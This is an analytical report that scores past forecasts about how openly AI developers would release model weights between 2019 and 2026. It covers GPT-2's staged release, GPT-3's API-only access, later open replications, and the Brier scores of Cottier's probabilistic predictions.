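# Forecasts of AI model openness, 2019 to 2026, and how they turned out

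## What openness means and how forecasts about it are scored

The openness of an AI model is the extent to which people outside the company that built it can obtain it, run it and change it. Some developers keep a model secret, some sell access to it, and others put it online for anyone to download. Since 2019, forecasters and scenario writers have had to assume which of these the makers of the strongest models would choose. The choice affects who could misuse a powerful model, how long a leading company or country could keep its advantage, and whether a government could still step in after something went wrong. Many wrote down their assumptions, sometimes with a date or a probability. By December 2026, enough time had passed to check a good number of these against events and ask why some had failed.

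### Weights and the degrees of release

Developers mainly choose whether to release or withhold a model's weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up most of a trained language model and determines how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put the usual file at under 256 gigabytes, small enough to share without trace. A user also needs inference code, the program that runs the model, but other developers can easily write their own. Anyone with both the weights and the code can remove the developer's content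 filters and fine-tune the model, training it further on new examples to change what it does.

There are several steps between full secrecy and full openness. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven. The following order works best for forecasts, from most closed to most open.

| Degree of release | What outsiders get | Example |
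|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | None, by definition |
| Paper only | A description and results the developer selected | Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) |
| API access | Answers through the developer's interface, sometimes fine-tuning, never the weights | Claude 4 (Anthropic, 2025) |
| Weights on request | The weights, for applicants the developer approves | The first LLaMA (Meta, 2023), before it leaked |
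| Downloadable weights | The weights, for anyone | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) |
| Full open source | Weights, training data and code | GPT-J (EleutherAI, 2021) |

An API, or application programming interface, lets other people's software send requests to the model. Researchers also call this structured access, because the developer can monitor the requests and cut off a user. Solaiman treats a model unknown to outsiders and a model known only from a paper as equally closed. Scoring forecasts requires distinguishing the two, because some forecasts were about whether laboratories would keep publishing at all.

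A model is closed if its weights stay with the developer, and open-weight if anyone can download them. Models whose weights are available on request fall in between, but seldom stay there. Solaiman called this kind of restriction unreliable because approved researchers can pass the files on. A model that leaks becomes open-weight whatever its developer intended. Staged release, as OpenAI practised it with GPT-2 in 2019, is more a schedule than a degree of openness. The developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest over some months and watches for harm between releases. Leaks can disrupt a planned schedule too. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

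Many companies call any downloadable model "open source", but hardly any of these models meet the stricter definition used for software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for an account of a model's training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with that account. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) graded 45 language models component by component and found that developers shared weights far more readily than training data or the code for safety tests. Licences add further restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

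For most forecasts, these differences matter less than whether a model is closed or open-weight. A missing dataset stops outsiders from rebuilding a model, but they can still use and alter the one they have. A licence doesn't stop someone who is willing to ignore it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade. A developer can release a closed model's weights but cannot reverse the release, because every downloaded copy is complete, works without the developer, and remains even if a website deletes its own copy.

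Someone who can download a model may not be able to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats access as a matter of resources, usability and usefulness as well as availability. Resources clearly matter, since the largest open-weight models will not run on an ordinary home computer. A forecast that "everyone" will have some capability is therefore a stronger claim than a forecast that someone will release the weights.

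### Four claims under one name

A forecast "about openness" may contain any of four claims, and writers often run them together.

- Withholding: the leading laboratories will publish less than before.
- Rivals: someone else will release weights of comparable strength, for example by replication, which means training a new model from scratch to match an existing one.
- Timing: how long the rivals will take.
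- Permission: whether governments will allow such releases.

Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. The release records of a handful of companies are enough to settle a claim about withholding. Testing a claim about rivals means looking at every other developer in the world, though a single release is enough to confirm it. A claim about timing requires a test score and two dates, and a claim about permission requires laws, export rules and official decisions. Claims about permission and rivals can also turn out differently, since a government may allow releases that no one then makes, or forbid them at home while a foreign developer goes ahead.

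A forecast can correctly predict what some laboratories will do but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a forecaster writes in January 2031 that by the end of 2032 the three leading laboratories, Alder, Birch and Cedar, will have stopped releasing weights, and that the public will therefore have nothing as good as Alder's current model. All three do stop, but in May 2032 a university consortium named Elm, which nobody had counted among the leaders, posts a model for download that beats Alder's January 2031 model. The forecaster's conclusion is wrong because she overlooked the possibility that another group would release a comparable model. Anyone who checked only Alder, Birch and Cedar would score her forecast as a success.

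### Measuring the lag

Claims about timing need a definition of how far behind open-weight models are. For a score *s* on some benchmark, that is, a standard test of what models can do:

lag(*s*) = (date an open-weight model first reaches *s*) − (date a closed model first reached *s* or more)

The words "or more" are there because models improve in jumps and seldom get the same score. Suppose Alder releases three closed models, one scoring 50 on 1 January 2031, one scoring 62 on 1 September 2031, and one scoring 70 on 1 April 2032. Elm then releases an open-weight model scoring 60 on 1 May 2032. No earlier open-weight model had reached 50. The lag at 60 is eight months, counted from the release of Alder's second model, the first closed model to score 60 or more. The lag at 50 is sixteen months, counted from the release of Alder's first. The lag at 70 has been growing since 1 April 2032 and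 can't be measured until an open-weight model scores 70 or more.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) does the same subtraction on a composite test score, but counts only open-weight models that beat all earlier ones. Of 324 models in the June 2026 data, 23 qualified. The restriction makes sense because most open-weight releases are small or specialised and were not meant to match the leading models.

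An eight-month lag can also be assigned to either of two dates. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* distinguishes a backward-looking view, which assigns the gap to the open-weight model's release date, from a forward-looking view, which assigns it to the closed model's release date. The question "How old are the closed models that Elm has matched?", asked in May 2032, is backward-looking and can be answered immediately. Forecasters usually look forward. The forecast "Open models will match today's best within a year" can't be resolved until a match appears or the year ends, and a lag measured today on older models is only indirect evidence about it.

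Measured lags also depend on what counts as a match. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each date, it takes the best open-weight model available, finds the latest day on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counts the days between. It then averages the results. The gap grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model, whereas the formula above records a lag only when a score is reached. The leading model counts as "not significantly better" if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the benchmark data, which is a low bar. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, its average for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

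The choice of test matters at least as much. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with benchmarks with private questions, probably in part because developers tune their models to tests they can see. None of these methods can account for a closed model that its developer never announced, so "the frontier" can only mean the best capability of any publicly known model.

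A lag between release dates differs from the time a particular person has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this lag from the time a skilled actor needs to get an adequate substitute by any route, and from the date of an actual attack or defence. A spy who steals weights waits less than the lag, while a hospital that must first find hardware and get a lawyer's approval may wait much longer.

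### The verdicts

This report judges each claim in a forecast separately, based on what had happened by early December 2026. A claim *held* if the predicted event happened by the date the author gave, and *failed* if the date passed without it. A claim is *mixed* if only part of it came true, or if the verdict depends on which defensible measure is used. For example, a forecast that the lag in early 2026 would be under five months is mixed because it held under Epoch AI's looser rule but failed under the stricter one. A forecast as a whole is mixed if some of its claims held and others failed, like the one about Alder, Birch and Cedar.

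A claim is *not yet due* if its date is still ahead or if it depends on a condition that has not occurred. Some claims resolve before their date. "No open-weight model will match Alder's first before 2035" failed on the day Elm's model appeared. The opposite forecast, that one would do so by 2035, came true the same day, and later events can't reverse that because released weights can't be withdrawn. Essays often make claims without dates, which can be scored on direction but not on timing.

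Held and failed are too coarse for forecasts that come with a probability. The usual measure for these is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25 on each.

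Because the difference is squared, a forecaster expects the lowest, and so best, score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes 70 per cent and reports it, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90 per cent, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50 per cent. A single score of 0.49 may be bad luck, since events correctly given a 70 per cent chance still fail to happen three times in ten. Telling a good forecaster from a poor one requires an average over many questions, and few people have answered many questions about openness.

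### When a scenario leaves open models out

Some of the forecasts are vignettes, stories with dates that describe how AI might develop. Their authors offer them as plausible futures, not as lists of probabilities, so even explicit ones are hard to score. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said in an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague story is more likely to come true, but that specific hypotheses have value even when a particular one is unlikely. A wrong detail in a vignette may therefore be one its author never thought probable.

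A scenario that barely mentions open models is even harder to score. The LessWrong post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* counts one passing use of the term "open source" in *AI 2027*, and complains that such scenarios seem to expect open models to play little or no part without explaining why. That inference is fair, since leaving open models out of a story that claims to cover the main forces of the next few years does suggest that its authors thought them minor. But the omission fits several beliefs. The authors may expect open-weight models to be too weak to matter, or they may expect governments to ban them. Those are two different forecasts, one about capability and one about regulation. The authors may also think such models will exist without changing the plot, or have cut them for length, and then there is no forecast to test. A critic can therefore judge the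 same scenario right or wrong by choosing one of these readings.

This report therefore scores a forecast's silence on open models only where its author has said what the silence meant. A co-author of *AI 2027* did so in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, writing that if AI masters cyberwarfare, open-source models will face restrictions unless someone finds a way to guarantee that nobody can train them to hack. This is a conditional claim about what will be permitted, and it can be scored against events. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* objects that a nearly 20,000-word essay on the coming one to five years by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, never mentions open models. That criticism may well be right, but the omission alone gives no prediction to score.

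## 2019: GPT-2 and the expectation that labs would publish less

### Before GPT-2

In the mid-2010s, the leading AI companies published most of their research. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their latest work at conferences, posted papers online and sometimes released the source code. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), called this "a high but not maximal degree of openness". OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, had made openness part of its name. In its official filings for 2016 and 2017, reprinted by Fortune (2026), it wrote that "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described the AI safety community as divided over which parts of AI research should be open.

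Bostrom's paper explains why a laboratory might want to stop sharing. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing ideas as promptly as possible. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader, which makes it hard for the leader to slow down. Bostrom imagined a safety measure that takes six months to build once the rest of a very advanced system works. In a close race, a team that spent the six months might lose its lead to a less careful one. He also saw advantages in openness. It made a small group less likely to capture the benefits of AI, and it let outsiders look for dangers that a developer had missed.

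These costs come when AI is very advanced, so Bostrom thought a project might publish freely for years and "switch to a closed development policy at the appropriate time". But he noted that nobody can rely on a developer's openness as a promise to share if the developer can withdraw it. He also saw reasons why laboratories might stay open, chiefly that talented young researchers want to publish and prefer employers who let them. The paper doesn't forecast which developers would switch.

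In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI gave no date or amount, and since it would decide how much to publish, the forecast was partly a statement of intent. In the same year, OpenAI dropped the sentence about openly sharing plans and capabilities from its mission statement, as the programmer Simon Willison found by comparing the filings.

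### The staged release

The first test came within a year, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue it for a page or more. About half of its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights.

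OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version of GPT-2, withheld the larger versions, and said it would discuss the decision again in six months. It did not announce a plan to release the models in stages until May.

| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What it still withheld | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The 117M model and code for generating text with it | The three larger models, the training data and the training code | People might use large models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
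| May | The 345M model, sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data | The 762M and 1.5B models, except from selected partners | 345M was much less risky than 1.5B, and many others could already train a model like it |
| August | The 762M model and a template contract for sharing models | The 1.5B model | It had found many good uses and little sign of misuse, but wanted to see its partners' research and how people used the 762M model |
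| November | The 1.5B model | The full training data | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse and wanted to complete a test case |

M stands for million and B for billion. OpenAI miscounted at first, so its later documents list the three smaller models as 124M, 355M and 774M.

Four research institutions got access to the larger models before the public did. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, summarised their contract. Partners could use the model only for approved research and had to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

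Between February and November, OpenAI went from asking what people might do with a large model to asking how much the largest model would add to the one already public. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2, and the average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the 1.5B model. This comparison is sensible for a single decision, but a developer that always compares a new model with its own previous release could end up releasing a dangerous model through a series of steps that each look harmless.

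### What OpenAI forecast

OpenAI attached no probabilities to its expectations and almost no dates. Its February post listed four malicious uses that it could "imagine" for models like GPT-2:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money

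It added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate.

In the post, OpenAI also made a forecast about rivals, writing that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce and publish its results. It claimed that its strategy "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this" and gave the AI community more time to discuss the implications, not that withholding would keep a model of this strength from the public permanently. It also quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing, said GPT-2 might be an early case of such concerns, and expected that they "may grow over time". In August, OpenAI wrote more firmly that the issues with large models would grow.

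By November, OpenAI had more evidence, and Solaiman and colleagues predicted that using language models, for good or ill, would come to require less skill and fewer resources. They thought someone would eventually build a public service for producing synthetic text in bulk, but could not say when. They compared the danger to that of simple apps for making fake videos, which let unskilled people do what had once taken expertise.

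### Copies and the search for misuse

Others quickly reproduced GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Most of the groups held back their strongest versions. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released their model Grover in stages, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version as large as the GPT-2 models then public. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his copy, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

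In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their replication of GPT-2. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their 1.5B model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000.

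The lag between OpenAI's announcement in February and the Brown release in August was about six months. OpenAI released its own 1.5B model three months later, in November.

OpenAI meanwhile looked for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into three groups: people with few skills, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as those working for states. They then monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but it had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. By November they had seen talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had not seen anyone writing code to do either.

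That is good evidence about the first group and reasonable evidence about the second. It is very weak evidence about the third, as OpenAI acknowledged, because such organisations do not plan on public forums. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was technically possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. Each resulting model produced propaganda broadly consistent with the ideology of its training texts.

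### The dispute over withholding

Many AI researchers disliked the decision. Some called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had chosen a staged release for Grover, approved of the gradual approach but doubted it needed so much fanfare.

The more substantial complaint was that outsiders could not reproduce OpenAI's scientific results without the code and full training details, as the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI* pointed out. The Brown copy did not fully resolve this. Gokaslan and Cohen could build a model of similar strength, but they could not tell whether they had filtered their data as OpenAI had, and they repeatedly tried to ask the GPT-2 researchers without success. Withholding therefore hindered people who wanted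 to check OpenAI's work more than people who wanted a similar model.

Cohen made a similar argument about defence. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text that such models had written. OpenAI's experiments only partly support him. Its best detector, which recognised about 95 per cent of the 1.5B model's text, was built on RoBERTa, a smaller model that does not generate text. Researchers without the weights could also train detectors on the sample outputs that OpenAI had published in May. But an attacker can fine-tune a model to write differently, and when OpenAI tried this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simple detector fell to 76 per cent. Outsiders needed the weights to study that problem on the largest model.

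OpenAI's defenders mostly argued that the GPT-2 release was practice for handling more capable AI. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who built a far more capable AI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create them if none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had done little good in this case because the work was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. This defence explains why OpenAI completed the staged release in November, even though other organisations had already released larger models.

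Researchers later made fairly good use of the lessons from GPT-2's staged release. Staged release was still a recommended method when Solaiman reviewed the options in 2023. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report, recommended having outsiders audit models during such releases. It also proposed that a neutral board choose who got early access, because auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they reported unflattering results. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2.

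### How the forecasts turned out

Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out far later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had feared. The most disruptive use so far, he wrote, was filling the web with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, took a similar view in *Our principles* (2026), calling the concern about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry".

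The forecast was right about what people would do with language models, though it gave no dates, but it failed as a reason to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, at least on the evidence found so far. Neither Clark nor Altman measured the harm, and nobody could monitor every use of the weights once they were public, so some misuse of GPT-2 may have gone unnoticed.

Clark offered a persuasive explanation for the error. He and his colleagues had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but very few organisations have OpenAI's skill and money. Misuse spread only when companies built interfaces that anyone could use. Solaiman and colleagues had already recognised this in November 2019, after nine months of watching how people behaved, and their forecast has proved more accurate than the February list. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had run so few experiments. It had compared synthetic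 news articles with real ones but had not tested its claim about impersonation.

OpenAI's forecast that others could copy and publish its results proved correct within six months. OpenAI predicted its own actions and also allowed for what others would do, a step the imaginary forecaster in the previous section missed.

OpenAI claimed that withholding the full model would limit who could publish such a model first and give people time to talk. The record on this claim is mixed. Withholding did give people time to talk. The public got a 1.5B model about six months later than if OpenAI had released everything in February, and during those months researchers discussed publication and some adopted staged releases of their own. The limit on who could publish first was much weaker. It excluded people without $50,000 worth of computing, but two students with a grant of computer time could still publish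 a model. For most of the six months, the delay depended on the restraint of groups that already had a copy.

Clark suspected that the strategy had backfired, because people built models such as OpenGPT-2, Grover and Salesforce's CTRL partly to prove OpenAI wrong. He thought there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2. That may be true of OpenGPT-2, whose creators announced that they had replicated the model "because you can too". Clark's explanation fits Leahy less well, since discussion with other researchers persuaded him to hold back. The number of copies is also a poor measure of failure, because if OpenAI had released the model in February, anyone could have downloaded it immediately instead of replicating it.

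The episode also supports part of Bostrom's argument. OpenAI had published its method in a paper, so the students lacked only computing power and data. They obtained the computing power from Google and reconstructed the data. Computing then became far cheaper. Clark estimated that a model that cost perhaps $50,000 to train in 2019 would cost about $250 in 2024, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the figure at around $20. On either estimate, no laboratory could have kept models this capable scarce for long just by withholding its own.

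The forecast that concern would grow proved correct. In the same essay that dismisses the worry about GPT-2, Altman warns that future models could make it easier to create a new pathogen and that models are getting better at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The concerns OpenAI listed in 2019 ranged from fake news to phishing.

The Charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less held. GPT-2 itself is weak evidence for this, since OpenAI had released all four models by November 2019. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API from 2020 but never released its weights, and released no new open-weight language model until gpt-oss in 2025. It is harder to judge whether the Charter was right that safety and security would be the cause. Because OpenAI was selling access to its models from 2020, it would have had a commercial reason to keep the weights private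 even if it had thought them harmless.

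## 2020 to 2022: GPT-3 behind an API and the first forecasts with probabilities

### Why GPT-3 was harder to copy

In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Given a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, it could often continue correctly without further training. Two students with a grant of computer time had copied GPT-2 within six months, but Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, took almost two years to publish a copy of GPT-3, and that copy was weaker than the original.

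The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was computing power. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis drawing on 42 interviews with people in AI research, gives estimates of about 2.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train GPT-2 and 3.1 × 10²³ to train GPT-3, roughly 124 times as many. GPT-2 also fitted on a single graphics processor, but anyone training GPT-3 had to split it across many machines, which few engineers knew how to do in 2020.

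OpenAI had eventually published all of GPT-2, but it published no version of GPT-3. From June 2020, approved users could send text to the model and receive its answers through an API. Ben Cottier, who later studied how models like GPT-3 spread, said OpenAI's strategy worked better for GPT-3 than for GPT-2 because GPT-3 cost more to train and was released only through the API.

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the architecture and training settings, so rivals knew what to build but mostly lacked the means. Shevlane calls this barrier a "compute moat". If very few organisations can afford to train a model and all of them restrict it, everyone else has to use one of their APIs and accept its rules. The strategy can work with several such developers, but it fails if any one of them releases the weights.

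One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the moat around GPT-3 was "tiny" and would last "a year, at best". That was right about rivals, since DeepMind had trained a better model within seven months. But a year was too short a forecast for open release, because in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, no open-weight model was as strong. The start-ups Cohere and AI21 Labs had built similar models but sold access through APIs, with rules much like OpenAI's. DeepMind kept its model private, as did Microsoft and Nvidia with one they had built together.

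### The case for structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed this way of releasing models as a general approach. Under structured access, a developer controls how people interact with its model, to prevent harmful uses and to stop anyone from getting around the controls by modifying or rebuilding the model. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, an early example, allowed uses such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned spam, and required individual review for sensitive cases such as writing social media posts. OpenAI could enforce these rules because every request passed through its servers.

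Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect and copy the file containing its weights, and with the right computer they can also use it to do useful work. A developer that publishes the file gives people both the information and the tool, while one that offers an API lets them use the tool without giving them the file. The dispute over GPT-2 had been about how much information to publish. Shevlane thought no amount could be right, because users would either know too little to run the model or know enough to do anything with it.

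His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. He sees GPT-2's staged release as the same kind of partial disclosure, because the smaller models were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news. An API's operator can also withdraw a capability that later proves harmful.

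Shevlane considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies that profit from selling access, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also doubted that publishing a model spreads power as widely as people assume, just as making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power to arrest people more evenly. He argued that each user can use the model but has no say over what others do with it, and that those who already have power may gain the most.

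The point about handcuffs is a good answer to people who consider downloading a model a form of democracy, but it offers little to those who distrust the company running the API. Outside oversight might have reassured them, but it was still only a proposal. Outsiders also couldn't study GPT-3's inner workings through the API. Shevlane suggested ways to let approved researchers do so, but several groups were unwilling to wait for that.

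### How long the copies took

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Cottier wrote for the think tank Rethink Priorities and published in December 2022, measured how long others took to catch up with GPT-3. Cottier spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted around 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. He uses "diffusion" to mean any way a developer gets something that another developer already had, whether by downloading it or by building an equivalent.

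He defined a "GPT-3-like" model in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* as one that uses all its weights on every input, predicts text, and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He found candidates in a public database and a list of Chinese models, and by asking people in the field. Two of the nine, Huawei's PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, did not meet the definition, but he included them because they appeared to be failed attempts to do so. He set a stricter test for a successful replication, which required the developer to train a model of identical architecture from scratch and come within 2 per cent of the original on the same benchmarks.

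The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, which DeepMind finished in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind did not announce it for another year. Meta released the first replication, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. On the 14 benchmarks available for both models, OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average, just within Cottier's limit.

| Rethink Priorities' estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
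|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier was 90 per cent confident that each range in brackets contained the true figure. Much of the fall in cost came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. Even so, Rethink Priorities identified computing as the main obstacle to building such a model, followed by engineering skill. Data was comparatively cheap, and the important ideas were mostly public. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital or from a partnership that included one.

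Google and DeepMind already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but before its release they had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size.

In January 2023 Cottier corrected the comparison with OPT-175B. Readers had told him that people who used the model found it much worse than GPT-3, despite its benchmark results. Cottier agreed that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication. The figure of 23 months therefore understates how long an open equivalent took. Meta also gave the full OPT-175B only to researchers it approved, so the model was not really open-weight. BLOOM, which anyone could download by July 2022, was also weaker than GPT-3. In mid-November 2022 Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3. On that evidence, more than 29 months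 had passed since GPT-3 without an open equivalent.

### The reaction against closed models

The groups behind GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM all wanted to widen access to large language models, which the leading laboratories had restricted. Cottier (2022) called this a "reactive push for greater openness" in *Publication decisions for large language models, and their impacts*.

Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, co-founded the volunteer group EleutherAI. By 2021 he wanted a public GPT-3, because he thought later models could be very dangerous and researchers with little money needed to study this one first. A Google program gave the group free computing, but far too little, and by December 2020 its members were ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered them its processors in exchange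 for help with testing. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the hardware. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

Meta's researchers gave a similar reason for OPT-175B, writing that restricted access had made it harder to study why large language models fail and how to make them less biased or toxic. BigScience, an open research collaboration organised by the AI company Hugging Face and French public bodies, trained BLOOM on a French supercomputer with about €3 million of state support. In its announcement, BigScience complained that universities, charities and small companies could hardly study or use models controlled by a few industrial laboratories.

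Having the weights also saved heavy users money. Rethink Priorities estimated that generating 150 million English words would cost about $240 in rented computing with BLOOM and about $4,000 through OpenAI's API, although someone would first have to get BLOOM running.

Clark had suspected that withholding GPT-2 provoked people into copying it, and the motives of these three groups suggest that withholding GPT-3 did too. This time, though, copying also required wealthy funders. EleutherAI depended on CoreWeave, BigScience on the French state, and OPT-175B on Meta's own budget. Whether such efforts continued would depend on whether funders like these kept paying for them.

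### What Cottier forecast

Cottier gave a 70 per cent chance that, in every year until AI transformed society on the scale of the industrial revolution, that year's top three language model developers would be more closed on average than the top three in 2022, which were Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. He expected developers to want to protect their lead and commercial secrets, and to avoid regulators' attention and blame for misuse.

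He was 65 per cent confident that Google would release fewer of its best language models than it did then. The number is lower because Google's record was mixed. It had withheld its recent models LaMDA and PaLM but had been more open with some earlier work. A former engineer told Cottier that Google withheld LaMDA mainly because of ethical concerns.

Cottier also expected the reaction against closed models to last at least five years, until December 2027, and based this on two claims. He gave a 70 per cent chance that at least one developer would stay within a year of the frontier and want to spread its capabilities deliberately. He named Meta as a candidate, though it had taken about two years to match GPT-3. He gave an 80 per cent chance that poorer groups would remain frustrated by their lack of access and would persuade a richer developer to help them, if a suitable one existed. Cottier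 gave no combined figure, but since the second claim is conditional on the first, the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent.

Cottier's 80 per cent forecast also assumed that the front-runners would stay more than two years ahead of everyone else in the ability to produce a state-of-the-art model, though he gave no probability for this. An open model could then arrive within a year only if a front-runner released it, which Cottier imagined a wealthy company doing.

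He thought there was a more than 50 per cent chance that this source of open models would shrink substantially after the five years. Either the leaders would be so far ahead and so unwilling to publish that nobody could replicate their work, or the developers that kept up would decide that releasing such powerful models was too dangerous. Many later forecasters relied on the second possibility.

Cottier said he had low to medium confidence in his predictions because he was generalising from a few cases in one field. He wrote that his probabilities for the broader claims would change by about 20 percentage points on average if language models turned out to be unrepresentative.

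### The scores so far

| Cottier's forecast | Probability | Position in December 2026 | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top three developers are more closed than in 2022 | 70% | They keep the weights of their best models and publish less about how they train them | Held so far; no end date | 0.09 if it lasts |
| Google releases fewer of its best models | 65% | Google keeps the Gemini weights and releases the weaker Gemma models | Held so far; no end date | 0.12 if it lasts |
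| A developer within a year of the frontier releases on purpose, to the end of 2027 | 70% | Open-weight models were about four to six months behind in early 2026 | Held so far; interim | 0.09 if it lasts |
| Poorer groups' demands persuade a richer developer to release, to the end of 2027 | 80% | The demand and the releases both continue, but the cause is disputable | Mixed; interim | Not scored |
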